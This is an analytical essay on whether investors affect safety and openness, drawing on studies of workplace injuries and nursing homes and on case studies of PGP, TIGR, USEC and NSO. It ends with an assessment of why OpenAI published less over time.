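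Attention from analysts can also help workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies with more analyst coverage, especially where internal oversight is weak. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety when presenting their results. This is a correlation too, but it suggests that the harm comes from pressure to meet an upcoming target rather than from outside attention.

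Taking a listed company private removes the quarterly forecasts. Private equity firms do this with money from their own investors, then try to make the company more valuable and sell it some years later. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, used data from a federal survey of workplace injuries and illnesses to study injury rates at the workplaces of listed American companies before and after such buyouts. The rates fell and stayed lower. The drop was between 11% and 15%, according to the University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*.

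Companies bought by private equity firms also committed fewer safety violations, so the fall in injuries probably wasn't just underreporting. An earlier draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018), found no fall in injuries at companies that were already private before the buyout, and linked the fall at listed companies to relief from short-term market pressure. Companies where injuries fell more were also more likely to return to the stock market later. The UCLA Anderson Review suggests that private equity owners want a clean record for future buyers to inspect. The main weakness of this evidence is that private equity firms choose which companies to buy, and may have picked ones whose safety was easy to improve.

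Private equity had the opposite effect on nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) used records from Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for older people, and found that private equity ownership raised patients' death rates by 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell. An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, estimated the increase at 10%, or 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years. That version counted deaths during the stay and the following 90 days, according to Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021).

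The researchers compared each home before and after its purchase with homes that private equity had not bought. Most American nursing homes are already for-profit, so the researchers could separate the effect of private equity from that of for-profit ownership in general. Homes took in healthier patients after private equity bought them, so a simple comparison of death rates would hide some of the harm. To correct for this, the researchers used an outside factor that affected which home a patient entered but should not otherwise have affected the patient's survival. The main weakness is that the 11% applies to patients whose choice of home depended on that factor, and not necessarily to every resident. Gupta and colleagues describe private equity's effects as "nuanced", with bad outcomes for a subset of patients.

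### Why the findings differ

The best explanation is that owners protect people from harm when the harm costs the owners money soon enough for them to care. An injury can raise a company's insurance premiums, make it harder to recruit staff and damage the safety record that a future buyer will examine. Caskey and Ozel's results support this, since the link between forecasts and injuries was weaker in states where injuries cost employers more, at companies that depended on government contracts and in industries with strong unions.

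Nursing home owners have fewer reasons of this kind. Constantine Yannelis, a researcher on the nursing home study, said in Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates* that homes have little incentive to improve care or even keep patients alive, particularly when they focus on short-term results. According to the article, profit margins are only 1% to 2% a year, so an owner who wants a high return has to find savings. An obvious one is to employ fewer nurses, and frail patients may be unable to notice the difference or move to another home.

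The studies also make different comparisons. Cohn and colleagues' main result is about companies that moved from public shareholders to private equity, while many of the nursing homes moved to private equity from another for-profit owner. Caskey and Ozel compared listed companies with one another. None of the three studies can show how safe a company would be without outside investors.

Companies that belong to charitable foundations come closer to that comparison. They are rare in the United States but more common in Europe. The founder of the Danish brewer Carlsberg, for instance, left it to a foundation. The economist Steen Thomsen and others have compared foundation-owned companies with conventional ones, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises some of this research. Foundation-owned companies are relatively profitable and seem better able to resist short-term pressure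 or stay loyal to a founder's purpose. They appear to do best when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers but still think of themselves as its owners. The article suggests that Anthropic's trustees, who served one-year terms at the time, were unlikely to develop that attitude.

This research shows that a company can do well commercially without a controlling owner who wants the highest return. But neither profitability nor loyalty to a founder's purpose measures safety, and a foundation that owns a brewery has little reason to reduce accidents unless its purpose requires it. Founders who give their companies to foundations probably differ from those who sell, so foundation ownership may not be what makes these companies patient. Hart and Zingales add that a board nobody can remove may keep incompetent managers in place, which matters more in a business than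 in a charity that mainly gives money away.

### Rare disasters

These findings carry over to catastrophic risks only in part, because a company's owners can lose no more than they have invested. Suppose a company worth $100 million has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the stockholders' expected loss is at most $100,000. A safety measure that removed the risk for $1 million a year would save society a great deal, but it would cost the stockholders more than it saved them. The owners of a company worth $1 trillion could in principle pay for the whole $100 billion, so they would have good reason to prevent the accident if they expected a court to hold the company responsible, though even they could not pay for a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity.

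Timing makes the problem worse. Caskey and Ozel suggest that managers may pay more attention to an approaching earnings target than to an injury that seems unlikely. This would be even more true of a disaster that has never happened. A private equity firm can show future buyers a lower injury rate, but it would struggle to show them that a one-in-a-thousand risk had fallen to one in two thousand. The fall in injuries after buyouts therefore gives little reason for optimism about catastrophic AI risks. The nursing home study is more relevant, since it concerns harm that costs the owners little, but it too deals with deaths common enough for researchers to count.

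AI companies' owners have a reason for caution that nursing home owners lack, because a global catastrophe would harm them too. This changes little for a small stockholder, since selling or keeping a few shares would hardly affect the odds of a catastrophe. A founder or large investor who could stop a release has a much stronger reason to do so, but only if they believe the danger is real.

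## What happened at encryption, genomics, uranium and spyware firms?

In four disputes over dual-use technology, the people involved left contracts, letters or public statements about what each side wanted. These records can help show whether a particular investor changed a particular decision, which injury and death rates cannot. The clearest case is in genomics, where a funder's contract delayed the publication of gene data. The other three are less clear. The buyer of an encryption company cut back on publishing the company's code, a uranium company threatened to quit a disarmament programme but stayed, and a spyware firm's lenders pressed for risky sales that its majority owners' representative refused.

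### PGP and Network Associates

Phil Zimmermann designed PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program that encrypts email and files, for human rights work and released it in June 1991. Users could read its source code and check it for back doors, hidden ways for outsiders to read messages. Network Associates, a security software company, bought his firm, PGP Inc., for $36 million in December 1997, according to The Register (2002). Zimmermann stayed on as a senior fellow to give technical guidance and look after the program's integrity.

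After the sale, Network Associates at first kept publishing the source code. In *A Statement from Philip R. Zimmermann* (October 1999), Zimmermann told users that anyone who distrusted the finished program could build a copy from the published code. The company did not let them pass that copy on to others or take over the product.

New senior managers took over Network Associates' PGP division in late 2000 and decided to publish less of the code. Zimmermann announced his departure in February 2001. He wrote in *Zimmermann leaves Network Associates* (2001) that the company had published the complete code of every version up to 6.5.8, but not that of the current version, 7.0.3. He was confident that 7.0.3 had no back doors because he had overseen its development, but users had only his word for this until the company published the code.

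Zimmermann said he left because Network Associates had "a different vision for PGP's future", while he wanted to work on protecting personal privacy. He did not say that he left because of the code, but the code and his stated reason are probably related, since *PGP Creator Bolts to Hush* (McCullagh, 2001) reported both his differences with the company and his view that it should publish the code. In an interview quoted in Webster's *Pretty Good Privacy creator resigns from Network Associates* (2001), he said he still expected the company to publish some of it.

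Network Associates owned the PGP name and its own version of the program, but it did not own the method. OpenPGP, an open technical standard that any company can use for free, describes how compatible programs should work. After leaving Network Associates, Zimmermann helped two other firms, Hush Communications and Veridis, build products on the standard, and he started a consortium to keep such products compatible. By June 2001, a dozen companies were developing OpenPGP products, according to Zimmermann's *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001).

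The original product did less well. Network Associates put PGP up for sale in November 2001 but received no acceptable offer. Early the next year it stopped developing the desktop version and told customers to expect no more bug fixes. Zimmermann suggested that it release the code under a permissive licence, and in July he asked it to do that or sell PGP back to him, according to Tober's *Zimmermann to Network Associates* (2002). He was still criticising the company a year later for all but shelving the program, according to Fisher's *A New Era for PGP* (2003).

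The buyer's commercial interests plausibly caused the cut in publication, since the sale moved the decision from Zimmermann, who wanted to publish everything, to managers who did not. But Zimmermann gives no motive for their decision and mentions no investor. They may have wanted to keep the code from competitors, or thought that publishing it was no longer worth the trouble. Network Associates also owned PGP during three years of full publication, which suggests that the purchase did not by itself commit the company to secrecy.

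### The Institute for Genomic Research and its funder

The geneticist Craig Venter set up The Institute for Genomic Research (TIGR), a nonprofit laboratory, in 1992. Its money came from Human Genome Sciences (HGS), a company that investors created at the same time to turn the laboratory's discoveries into products. Their agreement was to last ten years. Venter could study whatever he liked and publish all of it in scientific journals, but HGS could first examine new gene data for six months, or twelve months for genes it wanted to develop commercially.

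HGS also received all patent rights to the laboratory's discoveries, Bishopp reported in the biotechnology newspaper BioWorld Today. The delay made those rights more valuable because HGS could file patents and begin work on drugs before competitors saw the data. In May 1993, HGS signed a $125 million research agreement with the drug company SmithKline Beecham. William Haseltine, who ran HGS, said the company had persuaded SmithKline by showing that its technology worked and "that we had the exclusive rights to it".

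SmithKline received exclusive worldwide rights to drugs, vaccines and diagnostic products from the collaboration, according to Pink Sheet, a trade publication. HGS kept the rights to use the data in gene therapy and one other type of treatment. After selling SmithKline those rights, HGS could hardly let TIGR publish everything immediately, even if it had wanted to.

The money also paid for important science. In 1995 TIGR published the first complete genome of a living organism, the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae*, after the National Institutes of Health had rejected Venter's application for funding. The same year, Venter's team described DNA fragments from 30,000 human genes in the journal Nature, when scientists thought humans had 70,000 to 100,000 genes, as BioWorld reported. Without HGS, TIGR could have published sooner, but it might have had far fewer results.

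The two organisations parted in June 1997, five years early, on terms set out in a joint announcement (TIGR, 1997). HGS gave up its rights to TIGR's future work and no longer owed it payments totalling more than $38 million over the next five and a half years. HGS kept all patents on earlier work, including those not yet granted. TIGR agreed to stay out of commercial deals on certain protein drugs and related tests for four years, and to share with HGS the proceeds of any deals on human protein drugs in the next two. In return, TIGR and its non-commercial partners could use the earlier data for research.

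Within days, TIGR had released DNA data from 11 organisms, totaling more than 40 million base pairs (the paired letters of the genetic code), according to Bishopp. Venter called it the largest release of genomic information in history.

The $38 million probably overstates what TIGR gave up to leave the agreement, since HGS also wanted to end it. Haseltine said the alliance had been "of decreasing value over time", according to BioCentury's *Happy with their divorce* (1997). HGS's president, Melvin Booth, was pleased to have the $38 million for developing products without diluting shareholders. TIGR could now offer its future discoveries to other funders.

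This case is documented. The restriction was a term of the funding contract, and TIGR published a large amount of data as soon as it ended. But Venter had accepted the delay from the start, so the investors did not make an open laboratory secretive. They also only delayed publication by six or twelve months, which is a fairly mild condition for the money that made the research possible.

### The United States Enrichment Corporation

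In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian nuclear weapons over 20 years. Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had proposed the idea in 1991. The uranium was enough for about 25,000 weapons, according to Neff's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal*. Russia diluted the uranium until it was useless for bombs, then shipped it to the United States as fuel for power stations.

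The United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) bought the fuel on the government's behalf and resold it to power companies. The government owned USEC at first, then sold it to stockholders in July 1998 for about $1.9 billion. The preference in this case was therefore the government's rather than a founder's, although USEC had promised in a 1997 agreement to work to carry out the Russian deal in full.

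USEC had a reason to buy less Russian fuel because it also enriched uranium at two old plants in Ohio and Kentucky. Every Russian shipment replaced fuel those plants could have made, leaving less output to cover their fixed costs. This conflict existed before USEC had private stockholders, since Congress had already told it to make a profit. Neff writes that in July 1996 Russia offered fuel from 18 metric tons of weapons uranium, and USEC refused to take more than 12. The government pressed it to take more, and it ended up with 13.4 in 1997. USEC may not deserve all the blame for that shortfall. Russia stopped deliveries for much of 1997 because it could not sell the natural uranium it received as part of its payment, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress.

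Selling USEC to stockholders sharpened the conflict. USEC paid Russia a fixed price, adjusted for inflation, and the world price of enrichment had dropped below that. USEC still made money on the Russian fuel because it resold most of the fuel under older contracts at higher prices. But those contracts were running out, and USEC calculated that between October 1999 and the end of 2001 it would earn over $300 million less from the fuel than it had expected when the government sold the company. In the autumn of 1999 it asked the government for $200 million over two years and threatened to resign as the government's buyer if refused.

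According to GAO, USEC said that as a private company it had to stay profitable and maintain the greatest value for its shareholders. Its chief executive, William Timbers, told a House subcommittee under oath in April 2000 that the company had "a fiduciary responsibility to our owners with an obligation to create shareholder value". In the same testimony, printed in the House Committee on Commerce's *Privatization of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (2000), he said that USEC was still meeting its national security obligations and that the Russian fuel now cost more than USEC could sell it for. The claim about the fuel was true of new sales at market prices but not, according to GAO, of USEC's sales on average.

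Officials refused to pay, and Energy Secretary Bill Richardson wrote that USEC's real need "may be much lower, or zero". They also interviewed companies that might take over the job. In December 1999 USEC announced that it would stay, because its shareholders would lose more in the long run if it left. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, similarly argued that so much Russian fuel was coming to market that USEC needed to control it to protect its own interests. USEC could therefore cite its duty to stockholders as a reason either to stay or to leave.

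The government was poorly prepared for the threat. A presidential order in May 1998 set up a committee to oversee the deal and required it to establish procedures for choosing another buyer. The committee had no such procedures when USEC threatened to resign, and still had none a year later. It also kept no minutes of its meetings. A National Security Council official told GAO that a plan was unnecessary because USEC was unlikely to resign. The Energy Department pointed out that USEC would have had to keep buying until the end of the following year, which would have left time to find a replacement. GAO still wanted a written plan, partly to remind USEC that removing weapons uranium from Russia came first.

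USEC then tried to improve its margin by paying Russia less. In May 2000 it proposed that the price from 2002 be a three-year average of published market prices, less about 12%. A month later it announced that it would close its Ohio plant, and in December it filed a trade complaint against its European competitors. Both moves pushed up American prices, but the three-year average would have delayed any benefit to Russia. Neff estimated in the spring of 2001 that under the new formula USEC would pay Russia about $73 per unit of enrichment, instead of the $90.42 it was then paying, and resell it for about $105. On the planned 5.5 million units a year, Russia would have received roughly $96 million less annually.

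Russia might have stopped deliveries, as it had before when it thought it was earning too little. The Energy Department held up approval of the new price until January 2001, when the outgoing Clinton administration told Moscow that it favoured the offer. By then Russian officials had noticed that American prices were rising, and they waited for the new administration to review the offer. Neff wanted the government to appoint a second buyer to compete with USEC, so he was not neutral. USEC's spokesman, Charles Yulish, defended the company in Government Executive's *Meltdown* (2001). He said that somebody had to pay Russia, and that the government had chosen a commercial buyer over spending $8 billion of taxpayers' money.

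To protect the domestic fuel supply, the government made USEC agree, as a term of the sale, to keep both plants open until January 2005. But the agreement released USEC from this promise if, among other things, its credit rating fell below investment grade. That happened in February 2000, the same month its board approved the purchase of another 20 million of its own shares. Four months later, USEC announced that it would close the Ohio plant. The Energy Department then planned to spend $630 million, partly to keep it ready to restart. Many venture capital contracts also weaken a company's original commitments when the company does badly.

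The 1999 threat is a documented case of an obligation to stockholders working against a safety programme. USEC asked for the money to make up for profits it had expected at privatisation, and it tied its priorities to its shareholders in its own statements. But it has not been shown that stockholders reduced the amount of weapons uranium Russia destroyed. Officials told GAO that USEC had always paid on time and accepted its shipments promptly. The programme ended in 2013 after removing all 500 metric tons, according to an oral history by the Columbia Climate School (2026).

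### NSO Group's owners and lenders

NSO Group is an Israeli company that makes Pegasus, spyware that can secretly read a phone's data and switch on its camera and microphone. According to The Wire, co-founder Shalev Hulio said that he and Omri Lavie set three rules in 2010, before writing any code: they would sell only to government bodies, they would not see whom their customers targeted, and they would ask Israel's defence ministry to approve exports. The second rule made the first less useful as a safeguard, because NSO could not easily tell whether a government was spying on criminals or on journalists.

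In 2019 NSO's founders bought the company back from an American investment firm with help from Novalpina Capital, a London private equity firm. The deal reportedly valued NSO at $1 billion. According to *Battle over future of spytech firm NSO* (Cheslow, 2022), Novalpina borrowed $500 million to pay for it and put the debt in a holding company above NSO. The debt was about twice NSO's estimated revenue for 2018.

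Novalpina and the lenders had heard about the abuses. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, wrote to a Novalpina partner that only two paragraphs of his 11-page defence of NSO dealt with evidence of abuse, and it published the exchange (Citizen Lab, 2019). It also addressed the bank arranging the loan and prospective lenders in its *Open Letter to Jefferies Financial Group and Institutional Lending Firms*.

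NSO published a human rights policy in September 2019. According to McLaughlin, NSO scored countries that wanted to buy its products and said it had permanently dropped four clients, giving up $200 million in sales. The Times of Israel's *NSO chief calls blacklisting by US ‘an outrage,’ rejects ‘hypocritical’ criticism* (2022) reports a later interview in which Hulio said that NSO had sold Pegasus to 40 countries, refused 90 and disconnected the system seven times over misuse. If these figures are accurate, the policy cost the company revenue, but outsiders could not check them. Amnesty International (2021) said it was unclear whether the audits that NSO and Novalpina had promised had even begun.

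The company ran short of money in 2021. In July journalists reported that governments had used Pegasus against hundreds of journalists, dissidents and activists. In November the United States put NSO on a trade blacklist. The credit rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default and said it had only $29 million of free cash in June, according to Globes' *Moody's*. Novalpina's partners had meanwhile fallen out. The investors in its fund, who held 70% of NSO's parent company, had brought in Berkeley Research Group (BRG), a consulting firm, to manage their stake.

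That November NSO was in danger of missing its payroll, and Hulio asked BRG's managers why NSO should not start selling to risky clients again. 9to5Mac's *iPhone spyware maker NSO struggled to make payroll* (2022) quotes the Financial Times's account of the meeting. According to a passage reproduced in ArnoldIT's *NSO Group* (2022), Hulio wanted to revive a defunct internal committee and have it approve customers that NSO had marked as "elevated risk" in its own checks. The sales would pay salaries and service the debt. BRG's lawyers refused. Hulio then suggested moving the code and engineers to a new company that would not be on the blacklist. A loan got NSO through the immediate crisis.

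The lenders sided with Hulio. Their lawyers complained in December that BRG had stopped NSO from taking any new customers, according to court papers that Cheslow reviewed. They said they understood the need for caution, but that BRG's "blunt-instrument approach" had made the cash shortage worse. BRG's lawyers replied that the only possible new bookings for Pegasus since July were from elevated-risk customers. In a letter quoted in Gizmodo's *Here’s Why the World’s Most Infamous Spyware Maker Is Broke*, they accused the lenders of demanding that BRG "blindly" approve these sales without a proper review, and wrote that "in no circumstance" would BRG do so.

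Lenders are usually more cautious than owners, because they gain nothing extra when a gamble pays off. At NSO, though, new sales mainly put other people's safety at risk, and they would bring in the cash that the lenders needed. BRG told the lenders that NSO had to fix the problems that had led to its blacklisting, and it may also have worried about its own legal position if it approved a sale that led to abuse. The owners had little left to lose on their shares, which BRG later called "valueless" in London court filings, according to a news report that Unique Tokens reposted.

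Two American funds discussed taking control of NSO and closing its Pegasus business, according to Bloomberg Law's *NSO Lender Group Taps Banker as Spyware Firm Consider Options* (2021). BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that NSO was spending heavily on drone monitoring and data analysis to attract them. Integrity Labs offered $300 million for control of NSO and proposed to sell only to the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

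The letters document the lenders' pressure but do not show that it led to a sale, and BRG refused. The debt also can't explain the abuses that Citizen Lab reported before Novalpina borrowed the money. Pegasus remains in use. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports that researchers found it on a Serbian activist's device in 2026. Citizen Lab's *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (2026) describes repeated Pegasus attacks on a member of the parliament's inquiry into spyware. Neither finding shows when the customer bought Pegasus or whether NSO's lenders influenced the purchase.

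### Who regained their freedom

TIGR and Zimmermann could leave their investors because the investors did not own what they needed to continue their work. TIGR kept its scientists and the rights to its future discoveries, while HGS kept the patents on the old ones. Zimmermann lost control of the PGP code and name but could build on a public standard. Like an irrevocable open licence, the standard stayed available whatever the company's owner decided.

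USEC and NSO had no similar way out. USEC could have given up its role in the Russian deal, but it would have kept the same stockholders and lost the programme that gave it a public purpose. NSO could refuse risky customers only as long as it could pay its staff and lenders without those customers' revenue.

The kind of funding mattered too. HGS paid TIGR in instalments, so TIGR could get out of its obligations to HGS largely by giving up money it had not yet received. USEC and NSO each carried $500 million of debt from a change of ownership. USEC had borrowed the money to pay the government for its privatisation, and Neff put the interest at about $40 million a year. Neither company could return the borrowed money, because it had gone to the previous owners.

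## Did OpenAI become secretive because of its investors?

More than three years before OpenAI had any investors, its founders privately agreed that they would eventually share less of their work. But the need for investment probably did affect OpenAI's decision in 2020 to sell access to its GPT-3 language model instead of publishing it.

Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, blames Microsoft's money for more than OpenAI's secrecy. In a 2024 lawsuit he accused OpenAI of becoming a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, Fortune (2024) reported. His lawyer told the court that OpenAI had given up on open sourcing and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. According to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, a jury decided in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The court therefore never ruled on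 whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

### What the founders promised and expected

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. Its certificate of incorporation, attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity regulator, committed it only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Both statements left room for secrecy. The announcement also had a safety caveat that no longer appears on OpenAI's website. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces a version in which OpenAI wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the sentence on OpenAI's page now ends at "as possible".

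OpenAI made a firmer promise when it applied for tax exemption in 2016. It told the tax authorities that it would regularly release its results, share its software under open-source licences and make its research freely available to the public, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also said it did not plan to develop commercial products.

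The founders were less committed to openness in private than in public. Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it made their messages public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. In June 2015 Sam Altman suggested that the founders keep discussing which work to open-source and which to keep back. That November he planned a rule requiring board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

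In January 2016 someone wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, largely agreed. He argued that if AI suddenly became far more capable, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person who had enough hardware build unsafe AI. As AI came closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took the "Open" in OpenAI to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

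Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) quoted this email in its response to Musk's lawsuit, but the quotation in the main text ended just before those words. The omitted words suggest that openness was partly a way to compete with Google for researchers, and that OpenAI might drop it once it had other ways to attract them.

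OpenAI said something similar publicly in its 2018 charter. It still published most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The charter is weaker evidence than the emails because the founders were by then planning to look for investors. They had agreed on a for-profit company in the summer of 2017, according to OpenAI (2024). Citing safety as a reason to publish less would have been convenient for a laboratory about to start selling its work, though Sutskever had given the same reason two years earlier.

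### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam, and it quoted the warning in its charter.

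OpenAI then began what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions of GPT-2 a few months apart so it could check for misuse in between. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. In a study by two of OpenAI's research partners, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In November, OpenAI published the full model, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

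Some researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes research, that somebody had to create them, and that this mattered more than how dangerous the model itself was.

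Investors are a poor explanation for OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. OpenAI withheld the model in February 2019, a month before it announced its for-profit arm and five months before Microsoft invested $1 billion. It published the full model four months after Microsoft's investment, which would be surprising if Microsoft had wanted it kept secret. The timing isn't conclusive, since OpenAI was probably already talking to its first investors in February, and by November other people's replications of GPT-2 had left it with little to protect.

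### What the profit cap did

OpenAI (2019) called its new for-profit arm a "capped-profit" company. It negotiated a limit on each investor's return, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times the money they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits in later rounds. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion.

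| Return on a $10 million stake without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

The cap could make investors more cautious, but only if OpenAI was already a huge success. Suppose OpenAI could choose between a safe plan that would certainly return $1 billion on this stake and a risky one with an even chance of returning $3 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the risky plan is worth $1.5 billion to the investor on average. With the cap, it is worth only $500 million, so the investor should prefer the safe plan. Below the cap, the investor keeps every extra dollar and has the same reason to want sales as any other investor. The cap therefore did little to reduce commercial pressure in OpenAI's early years. The cap was also easy to loosen. The Economist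 reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed the rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. OpenAI then abolished the cap in its 2025 restructuring.

OpenAI's paperwork for investors began with a boxed warning that its duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit. In later versions, OpenAI told them to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI told California's attorney general that it could put all of its cash into research without owing investors anything. Investors and employees also signed agreements that the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

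Even OpenAI's critics thought these terms had legal force. In a letter opposing the 2025 restructuring, Not For Private Gain described the mission's priority in the for-profit arm's operating agreement as a safeguard that OpenAI should keep. This largely rules out legal duty as the reason for OpenAI's secrecy. Investors who had signed such terms would have had little basis to sue it for giving a model away, though they could still refuse to invest again.

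### GPT-3 and the first product

By early 2020, OpenAI was already less open than it looked. The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at its office and found that it worked quite differently from how it described itself in public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). Hao blamed fierce competitiveness and growing pressure to raise money.

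That year OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 but did not release the model's 175 billion weights. In June it began selling access through an API, which lets customers send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and get its output back. It gave three reasons at the time: the sales would pay for research, most people could not afford to run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it. OpenAI (2024) later put the financial reason more strongly, saying that it built its first product because, to raise more capital by 2020, it had to show that its technology could earn money before it achieved artificial general intelligence.

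In September Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) described the deal as a licence for Microsoft's own products and services. InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) pointed out that OpenAI went on selling access through its API, which made the word "exclusively" confusing. The exclusivity seems to have applied to the model itself. Other companies could pay to use GPT-3, but only Microsoft could build directly on the underlying technology. If OpenAI had then published the weights, it would have given everyone what it had just licensed to Microsoft. But OpenAI had chosen to sell access three months before it announced the licence, so the licence more likely made that choice hard to reverse than caused it.

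GPT-3 is the strongest evidence that investors made OpenAI more secretive. OpenAI had told the tax authorities in 2016 that it would share its software and had no plans for commercial products, and by its own account it later decided to sell products because it needed capital. The link between investors and the decision to sell is therefore documented, but the link to withholding GPT-3's weights is only plausible, since OpenAI never said it withheld them for investors' sake. Few customers would have paid much for a model they could download free, and the danger of misuse was a less obvious reason to withhold GPT-3 than it had been for GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in full only seven months earlier. But GPT-3 was far more capable, so OpenAI could have been sincerely worried about misuse.

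### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 gave no details of the model's size, hardware, computing power, training data or training method, and cited both competition and safety as reasons. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point, although he expected safety to matter more as models improved. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly in the past.

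His account is unusually useful because he had made the safety argument for secrecy seven years earlier and could easily have made it again. Competition is therefore the best explanation for the secrecy of the GPT-4 report. OpenAI had stopped publishing the weights of its leading language models by 2020, so the $10 billion Microsoft deal can't have started the change, although Musk's lawyer could point out that the report came only two months after the deal.

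It is harder to say whether investors made OpenAI care more about competition. Investors gained from any lead over Google, but so did OpenAI's staff. A laboratory funded by donations might have guarded its methods too, since it would still have needed to attract researchers and persuade donors that it was ahead. No public promise to an investor required OpenAI to hide GPT-4's size, so investor pressure is plausible only as an indirect cause.

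### Microsoft's contract and open weights

Microsoft had a commercial reason to dislike open weights. For years it was the only large cloud company that could sell access to OpenAI's models, and open weights would have let its rivals offer them too. The two companies did not publish the full terms of their 2019 deal, but it evidently did not ban all open releases, because OpenAI published the weights of Whisper, a speech-to-text model, in 2022.

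In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone could use the two models commercially. Amazon began offering them on its cloud the same day, which shows why an exclusive partner might have objected, but Microsoft offered them too.

Competition helped prompt this release. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. Days later Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he added that some colleagues disagreed and that changing course was not the top priority. In July he postponed the release for more safety tests. OpenAI also trained a copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this copy fell short of the company's threshold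 for high risk.

Microsoft announced in October 2025 that, under a new agreement, OpenAI was "now able" to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria. This implies that OpenAI had previously had less freedom to do so, or at least that its freedom was uncertain. Since OpenAI had released its open-weight gpt-oss models two months before the agreement, either the old terms already allowed models of that kind or Microsoft agreed to an exception. The announcement gave no details of the criteria, but they probably keep OpenAI's strongest models closed.

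The contract may explain why OpenAI released no open-weight language model between 2020 and 2025, but it probably isn't the only reason. OpenAI still keeps the weights of its leading models private, even though Microsoft gave up its position as exclusive cloud provider in April 2026. OpenAI's recent publications also fit Sutskever's 2016 email rather well. For example, Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released.

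### OpenAI's defence

Safety explains the GPT-2 decision best, competition explains the GPT-4 report and the return to open weights, and the need for money explains the sale of GPT-3. Competition and the need for money overlap because OpenAI was trying to keep up with richer rivals. Fortune (2019) explained that laboratories such as Google's belonged to companies with their own cloud businesses and did not have to pay market rates for computing.

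OpenAI's defence is that without investors it would have had little worth publishing. It raised $137 million in cash donations, but by 2019 it thought it would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence. It told the attorney general that GPT-3 took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as the first GPT model had two years earlier. Musk made much the same argument after he left. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote to OpenAI in December 2018.

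The need for so much computing also weakened OpenAI's bargaining position. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million of computing for $10 million, on condition that it help promote Microsoft's products. Musk wrote that the offer made him feel "nauseous". Microsoft dropped the condition within days and agreed that either side could leave at any time. OpenAI was probably much less able to refuse terms when it needed a billion dollars.

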